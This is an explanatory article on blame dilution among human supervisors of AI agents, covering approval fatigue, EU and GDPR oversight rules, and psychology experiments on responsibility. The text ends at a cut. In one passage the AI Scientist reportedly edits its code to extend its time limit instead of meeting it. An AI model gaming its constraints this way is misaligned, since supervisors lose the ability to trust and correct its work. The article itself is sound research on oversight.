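# Blame dilution among human supervisors of AI agents

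## What a human supervisor of AI is expected to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, the supervisor, watches, approves or corrects what an AI system does. Laws in the European Union and several countries outside it require this for some uses of AI, and many companies include it in their own rules. The supervisor is expected to notice the system's mistakes in time to stop them, but supervisors sometimes approve mistakes they could have caught. One proposed explanation is blame dilution, in which a supervisor feels less responsible for the result as the AI system does more of the work, and therefore checks it less carefully.

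Suppose a software developer uses a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code for her. She has kept the setting that makes it ask her permission before it runs a command or changes a file. By late afternoon she has approved ninety-nine harmless commands that listed files, ran tests and installed a library. The hundredth is a long command that deletes a folder. The folder's name looks familiar, the agent has been right all day, and she clicks "approve" after about a second.

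A supervisor who clicks to approve an agent's command satisfies the rule that a person must approve it, but her click does not show whether she would have noticed a wrong folder name. She might miss the error because she is tired, because she has learned that the agent is usually right, or because she has come to see the outcome as the agent's doing rather than hers. Only the last cause is blame dilution, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

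Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent prompts developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that developers approve 97 percent of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Since August 2026, an automated check has made these decisions by default in new sessions on several of the company's plans, though users can still choose manual approval.

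### Agents, and where the person stands

An AI agent turns a goal stated in plain language into a plan and carries it out with software tools. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes two parts: a large language model that interprets the goal and produces the steps, and an "action layer" that connects the model to files, browsers, databases and other services. A chatbot mostly returns an answer and leaves the user to act on it.

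Passi and Singh, who observed the use of coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, point out that the user of an agent hands over discretion as well as labour, because the model also decides how to do the task. Their example is the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who looked only at the finished results could easily have missed this.

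A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until they approve, as with the developer and her hundred prompts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The same developer would be on the loop if she let the agent run and read its log as it scrolled past, ready to stop it. Some writers use "in the loop" more broadly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data while a system operates. The narrower usage is helpful because inattention has different effects in the two positions. An inattentive person in the loop still clicks, so the record shows an approval, whereas an inattentive person on the loop does nothing and the system carries on.

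Neither approving every action nor reviewing only the overall pattern suits an agent that takes many small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she gives up the time she hoped to save. If she reviews only the overall pattern of replies, she may discover a breach of confidence after the message has gone out. Passi and Singh observe that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user has more reason to relax and fewer chances to see a failure.

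The engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose theory of supervisory control Baum and colleagues take up, divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues single out monitoring as the one people find hardest to do well over time, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies.

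In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem, which she called the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. This account does not depend on how responsible the operator feels.

### Responsibility, blame and attention

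Everyday speech runs together several ideas that the evidence requires us to separate.

- Felt responsibility is how far supervisors themselves think the outcome is theirs to answer for. A developer whose agent has deleted the wrong folder thinks, "I should have read that line."
- Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone who can reward or punish. A loan officer knows that her manager will ask on Friday why she accepted the system's refusal of an applicant.
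- Blame is what other people assign to someone after harm has occurred. After a crash, newspaper readers fault the person in the driver's seat.
- Vigilance is sustained attention that is good enough to notice a rare error in time to act. Late in a long session, a radiologist spots the one scan that the software has wrongly marked as clear.
- Automation bias is following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A recruiter turns down a strong candidate because the screening score is low.
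- Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. After a month without incident, a control-room operator looks at the display every ten minutes, where she used to look every minute.

How responsible a supervisor feels can differ from how responsible others hold them. A nurse may feel fully responsible for a dose that nobody will ever ask her about, and a safety driver may be blamed for a collision that he never regarded as his doing. Automation bias and complacency often occur together, but complacency concerns how closely someone monitors a system, while automation bias concerns what they accept or overlook. Either can lead to nominal sign-off, which is approval without a check that could have revealed an error.

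### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain uses in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Ordinary software development is not on the EU's list, so the developer with her hundred prompts works under her employer's rules and the product's settings.

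Under Article 14, the companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article names as automation bias;
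- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers certain systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum cases where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

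The clause on automation bias is unusual because it turns a psychological finding into a legal duty. It requires only that the supervisor be able to stay aware of this tendency, and a person can know about a bias and still act on it.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems that reach the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities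 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they changed some of the surrounding rules. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission can now limit the oversight duty for some products where other EU law protects people at least equally well. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

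Human involvement also matters under an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22, which the law firm William Fry quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* lists the exceptions: a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or the person's explicit consent. The restriction does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. An organisation can therefore escape it by adding a person to the process, and has an incentive to choose someone who costs little and has no effect on the decisions.

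An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Where the law permits a fully automated decision, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says these safeguards cannot be token gestures either, though they require a human reviewer only case by case.

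Article 22 may change. The EU is negotiating a separate package of amendments to the GDPR, which included a proposal to weaken the article. An early compromise draft among member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In October 2026, member states agreed on their negotiating position on the package, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing text remained in force.

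### Why presence is easier to require than attention

An inspector can quickly confirm that a company has appointed a supervisor, trained her and given her a stop button, but it is much harder to confirm that she pays attention. Langer and colleagues describe two ways authorities might test compliance with Article 14.

An auditor can turn the article into a checklist, with items such as whether the company has told the supervisor about overtrust, whether she has received adequate training, and whether a stop button exists. The auditor can check most of these by reading documents and looking at the screen. The alternative is an empirical test, in which supervisors monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The checklist is cheap, but a company can pass it even if its supervisors catch no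 errors. The empirical test measures how well people supervise the system, which is what the law is meant to ensure, but it is expensive and requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and a change of staff or a software update may make a new test necessary.

Langer and colleagues favour some combination of checklist and empirical test, for instance testing wherever the checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper reports no trial of either method. But it is hard to dismiss their warning that until regulators define effective oversight concretely, almost any arrangement can pass as compliant, and a company can later defend its choice as the best one possible.

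Proposals for checking human oversight already lean towards what is easy to verify. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. For human oversight, these include confirming that an operator can take control at any time and assessing whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. Both check ability, so an operator could pass them and still not pay attention while supervising the system.

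Careful and careless supervision usually produce the same record. Suppose that one command in two hundred is harmful. A developer who approves every command unread makes the right decision 99.5 percent of the time. Over two hundred commands, her log differs by one entry from that of a colleague who reads every line and stops the harmful command. On most days, when no harmful command comes up, the two logs are identical. Approval rates and audit trails are therefore poor measures of vigilance unless someone also knows where the errors were. To measure vigilance, researchers use hidden-error tests, in which they plant a known error in a system's output and record whether the supervisor notices it. The catch rate is the share of errors that supervisors notice and stop.

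### The blame dilution hypothesis

A low catch rate shows that supervisors are missing errors, and leaves the reason open. The blame dilution hypothesis supplies a reason in the form of a chain with three links:

the AI does more of the work → the supervisor feels less responsible → the supervisor checks less.

Either step in the chain could fail. People might hand most of a task to a machine and feel just as responsible as before, perhaps because their name is on the result. They might also feel less responsible but keep checking as carefully as ever, out of habit or because their employer counts the checks. People do check less when an AI does more, but this doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Fatigue, fading skill or reasonable trust in a system that is usually right could have the same effect on supervisors who feel as responsible as ever.

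Different kinds of evidence test different links between the AI's share of the work, how responsible people feel, and how they check the work. Questionnaires in experiments can show whether people feel less responsible as the AI does more of the work. Experiments that make people more accountable and then measure how much they check give some evidence about whether responsibility affects checking. Driving studies, radiology studies, hidden-error tests with coding agents, and records from systems in use show how well people check when a machine does much of the work, but they cannot show that felt responsibility played a part unless the researchers also measure it.

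Other people judge who is to blame after the harm is done, so these judgements fall outside the chain. They still matter to it because they affect what supervisors can expect to answer for. Passi and Singh warn that the users of agents may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

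## Why a supervisor might check less: two explanations

Psychologists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people often do less when they believe that others share the job. The blame dilution hypothesis extends this finding from groups of people to a person working with a machine. The other explanation is that checking takes time, and the more reliable a system is, the less often that time prevents a loss. A supervisor who weighs the time against the benefit can check less while feeling just as responsible.

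### Sharing a duty with other people

Darley and Latane (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are slower to help when they know others have also noticed an emergency. A student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be one, two or five other students. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to choke and plead for help. The intercom carried only one microphone at a time, so the student could not know what anyone else was doing.

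Among students who believed they alone could hear him, 85 percent went for help before his voice cut out, about two minutes into his second turn. The figure was 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who believed four others were. Darley and Latane call this diffusion of responsibility. They suggest that each listener felt less responsible for helping, expected less blame for doing nothing, or assumed that someone else had already gone for help.

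The experiment cannot distinguish between these three possibilities, and it did not directly measure how responsible the students felt. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that the other listeners had not affected what they did. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were hardly indifferent.

A victim can still get help when responsibility is diffused across a group. If each of five listeners has a 31 percent chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent. That is almost the same as with a single listener, although help comes more slowly. When a person supervises an AI agent, no one else is there to act if the supervisor doesn't, because the only other party is the agent that made the mistake.

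A similar drop occurs in tasks that involve no emergency. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked male students to shout or clap as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71 percent of the sum of their members' solo sound pressure, groups of four 51 percent, and groups of six 40 percent. Some of this loss came from poor timing and sound waves cancelling each other. To remove those causes, a second experiment used blindfolds and headphones so that students sometimes shouted alone while believing that others had joined in. They shouted at 82 percent of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner, and at 74 percent when they believed they had five. This reduction in individual effort is called social loafing.

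One explanation Latane and colleagues offer is incentives. If n people share a reward equally and nobody can tell who did what, each person gets back only 1/n of what their own effort adds. On this reasoning, people should work equally hard in groups of any size if an observer can identify and reward each person's contribution.

### When the other party is a machine

A supervisor will treat a machine like the other listener or the other shouter only if she believes it is doing some of the same job. For example, a developer may think that her coding agent has already tested its own command, or that an automatic filter will stop anything dangerous. Her effort must also be hard to identify, as it is when an approval log records her click but not whether she read the command. Blame is harder to share with a machine because nobody can punish it, so she would have to expect to share the blame with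 the company that built the agent or with her employer.

Whether the machine seems to act for itself may also matter. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly people perceived a connection between their own actions and the events that followed. This sense of agency fell when people worked alongside a robot, much as it did alongside another person, but not when they worked alongside an air pump that had the same influence on the task. Sense of agency is related to felt responsibility, but a person can feel little control over an event and still think they must answer for it.

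*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) looked for social loafing in people who worked with an industrial robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that the robot had apparently inspected and marked. The marks covered every defect for the first three quarters of the session but missed five after that. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same amount of it with the mouse, and gave similar ratings of how responsible they felt.

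Social loafing could explain the lower catch rate, but so could complacency, since the robot had marked every defect until then. The statistical evidence is also thin, because the reported result (Z = −1.83) passes the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test. A single rating at the end of the session may have been too coarse to detect a small change in felt responsibility. By contrast, *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who had help from a text-based assistant on a task tended to cede responsibility to it.

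People can put less effort into checking and still catch about as many errors. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people inspect images for rare targets, one after the other, in a task that simulated reading mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspectors' marks searched for less time, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Cymek found no sign of loafing among second inspectors who could not see the marks. A supervisor who reviews an agent's finished work is more like the inspectors who saw the marks, because she can usually see what the agent concluded.

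### What a check is worth

The cost-benefit account fits in one line. A check pays the supervisor only if

p × d × s × L > c

where

- p is the error rate, the chance that the action in front of her is wrong;
- d is the chance that a check finds the error;
- s is the share of the loss that she feels is hers;
- L is the loss if the error goes through;
- c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a harmful command costs $10,000, a check finds half of all harmful commands, and the developer's time for one check is worth $5. The table shows what a check is worth at the start, after the agent becomes twenty times more reliable, and after the share of the loss she feels falls to a twentieth of its starting value.

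| Situation | p | s | Worth to the supervisor | Worth to whoever bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| More reliable agent | 0.05% | 1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Weaker felt responsibility | 1% | 0.05 | $2.50 | $50 |

A supervisor stops making a $5 check when it is worth only $2.50 to her. This can happen because the agent has become more reliable or because she feels less responsible. Checking 1,000 commands costs $5,000. If the agent has improved, those checks would prevent an expected $2,500 of damage, so skipping them can be sensible. If it still errs 1 percent of the time, they would prevent an expected $50,000 of damage, and a supervisor who skips them has a distorted view of what is at stake.

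s may fall because responsibility is divided, as in the 1/n argument of Latane and colleagues. If the developer and her agent split the responsibility evenly, s is 0.5, and a check on the agent with a 1 percent error rate is still worth $25 to her. She would gain by skipping it only if her share fell below a tenth. At an error rate of 0.15 percent, however, a check is worth $7.50 to a supervisor who feels fully responsible and $3.75 to one who feels half responsible, so an even split is enough to stop her checking. Dilution has the most influence when the system is so reliable that checking it is barely worthwhile.

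Agents that gain access to more systems can do more damage, which raises L. Checking the more reliable agent becomes worthwhile again once the possible loss exceeds $20,000. If errors become twenty times rarer but each one becomes twenty times more expensive, a check is still worth $50. A supervisor who checked less because the agent had improved would then be making a costly mistake, and she might not discover it for a long time because errors are so rare.

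A larger L also makes the supervisor with weak felt responsibility check again, provided that her share stays at 0.05. But her share may shrink as L grows, because an employee can lose her job over an error but cannot lose a million dollars she does not have. If she counts only her own losses, which cannot exceed $2,000, a check on the agent with a 1 percent error rate is worth at most $10 to her, however great the damage. The same check is worth $5,000 to the people who would lose the million dollars. Felt responsibility has no such limit, so it could matter more as agents become more powerful.

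### Telling reliability from dilution

The inequality multiplies p by s, so supervisors might check less because either one has fallen. To tell which, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant. She might plant errors in 1 percent of an agent's commands, tell every supervisor the rate, and warn half of them that they will have to explain any error they miss. If the supervisors she warned check more, the difference cannot come from the error rate. It could still come from fear of punishment, so she also needs to ask them how responsible they feel for the outcome.

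Alternatively, she can keep the instructions the same and lower the error rate to 0.05 percent. If supervisors learn of the change and check less while feeling just as responsible, they are probably checking less because errors are less likely.

Researchers studying why supervisors check less should also ask them to estimate the agent's error rate. A supervisor who believes an agent errs once in 2,000 commands, when it really errs once in 100, will skip checks worth $50 each, even though she may feel fully responsible. Because she has misjudged the error rate, accurate information about it would help her more than a reminder of her duties.

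### How much of the decision is the supervisor's

A supervisor might feel less responsible because she really does contribute less. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of that contribution, which they call causal responsibility. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that one can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final action, the person's responsibility is

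Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The ratio is 0 if the recommendation determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of it.

Take a loan officer whose system recommends "yes" for half of the applicants and "no" for the other half. She follows each kind of recommendation 95 percent of the time. Her own decisions then also divide evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is

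H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

and her responsibility is about 0.29.

The number measures how much influence she had, but not how well she used it. A loan officer who overruled the system whenever a twenty-sided die came up 1 would also score 0.29. One who read every file and found that only one recommendation in 200 needed correcting, with her corrections split evenly between "yes" and "no", would score only about 0.05. The measure also works poorly for permission prompts. A coding agent that asks for approval always recommends "yes", so its recommendation carries no information. A developer who refuses even one command scores 1, and the formula divides zero by zero for a developer who never refuses.

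Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that picks out targets and needs an operator's involvement. They assume the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' priorities. In their example, the operator's responsibility falls below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. Her responsibility is the same whether she must authorise each engagement or can only stop it. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop cannot by itself ensure a meaningful human contribution.

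In this model, an operator who defers to a better machine is behaving sensibly, and her sense of responsibility may depend on how much she influences the outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found a strong correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings of their own responsibility. But the model averages over all decisions, most of which would have turned out well without the operator. When an agent errs, harm follows only if the supervisor misses the error, and she could have prevented all of that harm by catching it. A small average contribution is therefore a poor reason to feel responsible for only a small share of the loss.

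People seem to blame others more when those others could have changed the outcome. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, asked students to assign blame within an imaginary team of four. The team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. The students gave A an average blame rating of 5.75 out of 10 when everyone failed, and 3.69 when only B succeeded. They blamed A most, at 6.95, when C and D succeeded but A and B both failed, because either A or B could then have saved the team. A supervisor who misses an agent's error is in much the same position as A in that last case. However, the students were judging imaginary players, and people may be more lenient with themselves.

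### Long watches and rare errors

In the examples so far, d, the chance that a check finds an error, is fixed. But it can fall even when supervisors feel fully responsible and don't want to save effort.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over a long period of watching. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with a task that resembled radar work. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and responded when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, although they had no partner or machine to share the job. If this is why a developer misses a harmful command late in the afternoon, she should do better after a rest, even if the agent's error rate and her sense of responsibility stay the same.

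Rare targets are also easier to miss than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images resembling X-rayed luggage missed a much larger share of targets when 1 percent of the images contained one than when half did. Cancers are even rarer in breast screening, at three to five per 1,000 cases according to Cymek.

Some of this effect could come from sound statistical reasoning. In the signal detection theory that Douer and Meyer use, an observer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should report an error only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to appear with an error as without one, where p is the share of cases that contain an error. That ratio is 1 if half of the cases contain an error, 99 if 1 percent do, and 1,999 if 0.05 percent do. A supervisor can notice an odd folder name and still approve the command because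 nearly all such doubts have come to nothing. But if a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $5, she is demanding too much evidence. At an error rate of 1 percent, those costs lower the required ratio from 99 to about 0.05, so she should stop the command on a weak suspicion.

An improvement in the agent can therefore lower d as well as p. If the error rate falls to 0.05 percent and the chance of finding an error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a check is worth $1.50, even to a supervisor who feels fully responsible. It would be worth $2.50 if the chance of finding an error had stayed at 0.5. Cymek notes that airport X-ray equipment inserts fake images of threats into the scans so that screeners see threats more often. This remedy does not depend on the screeners' sense of responsibility.

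## Experiments that ask supervisors how responsible they feel

According to the blame dilution hypothesis, supervisors feel less responsible as an AI does more of the work. Several research teams have tested this by giving people a task alongside an AI, real or imagined, and asking how responsible they felt or how much control they had. The results seem to conflict. In an experiment with a simulated drone, people felt less responsible only when the AI left them a single option. In experiments about bank loans, people took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human colleague.

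### A drone supervisor with fewer and fewer options

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from the drone's camera, shown beside readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Near the end of each video, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble, for example because its camera had failed or it was heading for trees. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

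A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. In the first nine trials, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action available. In the tenth trial, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a crash to judge. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale, along with similar statements about the system and its developer.

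People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and saw a weaker connection between their own actions and the crash. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six options. Felt responsibility dropped only when the AI ruled out five of the six actions, although blame dilution might lead one to expect a gradual decline as the AI ruled out more of them. With about 70 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small decline between six options and two.

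The one-option group did not hold the developer any more responsible than the other groups did. The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but its results include a significant difference in those ratings between the groups with one and six options.

Some of the gap in felt responsibility may come from earlier trials. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of the same 274 people. Its estimates imply that in the first trial about half of the people with two options saved the drone, as did about a third of those with six. People with one option hardly ever crashed before the tenth trial. When people with more options rated their responsibility for "the crash", some may have been thinking of an earlier crash that they really had caused.

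### Safer decisions and sham choices

The one-option group also decided faster and more accurately. By the ninth trial they took about 2.9 seconds, compared with about 3.6 in the other groups. But their accuracy came from the AI, because the one available action was always right. A system that carried it out automatically would have saved every drone, so supervisors could only make the result worse, by refusing or running out of time.

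Removing options can make the drone safer, but it can also remove the sense of responsibility that was one reason for having a supervisor. There was no middle ground in this experiment, because only removing the choice altogether raised accuracy significantly.

Giving supervisors only one option might be safer, even though a real AI would sometimes leave only a wrong action available and the supervisor could do nothing about it. In the ninth trial, about 62 percent of the participants with two options saved the drone, so an AI that was right nine times out of ten would have done better without them. These participants were beginners, and trained pilots might do much better.

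Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which make no practical difference. The option to reject every action was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not save the drone, and people used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

The tenth trial suggests that a sham choice can make people feel responsible. Nothing could have saved the drone, yet participants who had extra options felt more responsible for the crash than those who did not. The appearance of a choice seems to have been enough here, although Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. An employer could use worthless options in the same way, to make supervisors feel answerable for failures they could not prevent.

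A permission prompt from a coding agent also presents a single action, but a developer can prevent harm by refusing a harmful command. In this respect she is more like a drone supervisor with two options. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that permission prompts in themselves make people feel less responsible.

Participants rated their responsibility only once, at the end, but rated how meaningful the work was four times. In the one-option group, the meaningfulness rating fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale in only ten trials, while in the six-option group it stayed at about 5.3. Nobody knows whether felt responsibility would decline similarly over months in such a job.

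### Sharing a mistake with an AI or with a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a human who handled loan applications at a bank in a team of two, with either an AI or a second human. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than clients could repay. The story did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants rated the first human's share of the responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100.

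That person received about 10 points more when the partner was an AI. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves in the role:

| Experiment | Human in the team | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
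| 4 | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the AI as a constrained implementer that works within instructions and limits set by others. The human therefore appears to be the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous the two team members were relative to each other. The human scored about 70 out of 100 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in responsibility. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, so the experiment does not show whether it caused the rise.

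They also tested two other explanations. Working with an AI did not make participants feel a greater threat to their self-worth. Participants attributed less of a mind to the AI than to a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The effect is consistent, but participants only imagined the situations. None had examined a loan application or had anything to lose by accepting responsibility, and people may be more defensive when their own job is at risk. All four experiments concern lending, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them.

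### Less control beside a virtual partner

The lending experiments compared an AI with a colleague, but had nobody work alone. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) compared working with an artificial partner to working alone, in two online experiments with 123 and 102 people. Participants had to press a key to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. In some rounds they had a partner called Bobby, a program with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. It was set to act in 30 percent of trials, and only when the circle was close to full size.

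After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In trials where they stopped the circle themselves, the average was 69 when they worked alone and 63 when they worked with Bobby. In the second experiment, the averages were 72 and 62. That experiment also included rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act, where the average was 70, about the same as when working alone. The drop therefore seems to depend on the partner's ability to act.

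The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that a direct question such as "Did you do that?" can seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect measures. Le and colleagues used one called temporal binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. In this game, pressing the key produced a tone, and the circle changed colour roughly a second later. Participants then held down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. Le and colleagues divided this time by the true length of the gap and took a lower score, meaning that the gap seemed shorter, as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

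The average score was 0.98 when people worked alone and 0.91 when they worked with Bobby. In the second experiment, the averages were 0.89 and 0.84. So the timing measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in the same rounds in which people reported less control. Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect a conscious judgement about responsibility, while the timing reflects a more automatic link between an action and its effect. That link may be stronger with a partner because people who could have left the job to Bobby chose to act themselves.

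The evidence from timing is the weaker of the two. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times as likely if the partner affected timing as if it did not, which Le and colleagues class as anecdotal evidence. They also acknowledge that researchers dispute what temporal binding measures, because some have found it with involuntary movements. *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, an experiment with 28 people, found the opposite pattern. On a timing measure, people had a much weaker sense of agency when they worked with a bare motor.

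The control ratings are more relevant to supervision, but control is not the same as responsibility. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, wrote that participants felt less responsible for the outcome, but they had used the slider to rate their control. The drop in control ratings may also have little to do with AI. In three experiments from a thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, control ratings fell whether people thought their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

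### How much people think they contribute

Douer and Meyer compared people's ratings of how much they had relied on a system with what they had done. In two experiments, 90 students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A system showed its own verdict in red or green. From the students' decisions, Douer and Meyer calculated causal responsibility, the entropy measure of how far a person's decisions go beyond the machine's recommendation. The students then rated statements about how much they had relied on the system.

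In the first experiment, each student used both an accurate system and a less accurate one. The task was easier for some students because the defective items differed more clearly from the good ones. On a seven-point scale, students with the easier task rated their own contribution at 4.9 with the less accurate system and 3.9 with the accurate one. Those with the harder task gave ratings of 4.3 and 2.5. Across the six group averages from both experiments, self-rated responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with responsibility measured from behaviour, but a correlation between group averages does not show how well any individual judged their own contribution.

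The students' opinion of the system predicted their self-ratings better than their measured contribution did. A supervisor who overestimates her agent may therefore believe she contributes less than she does.

Contributing more did not always improve students' decisions. Students with the harder task and the accurate system would have had a causal responsibility of 12 percent if they had made the best use of its verdicts, but their actual figure was 46 percent. They overruled the system too often and would have done better by following it every time.

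A separate item addressed responsibility more directly than the statements about reliance, which did not cover who should answer for a mistake. It concerned whether a person who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the harder task rated this 5.9 on average for the less accurate system and 4.3 for the accurate one. They evidently thought that a better system reduces a person's responsibility without removing it.

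### When people delegate a chance to cheat

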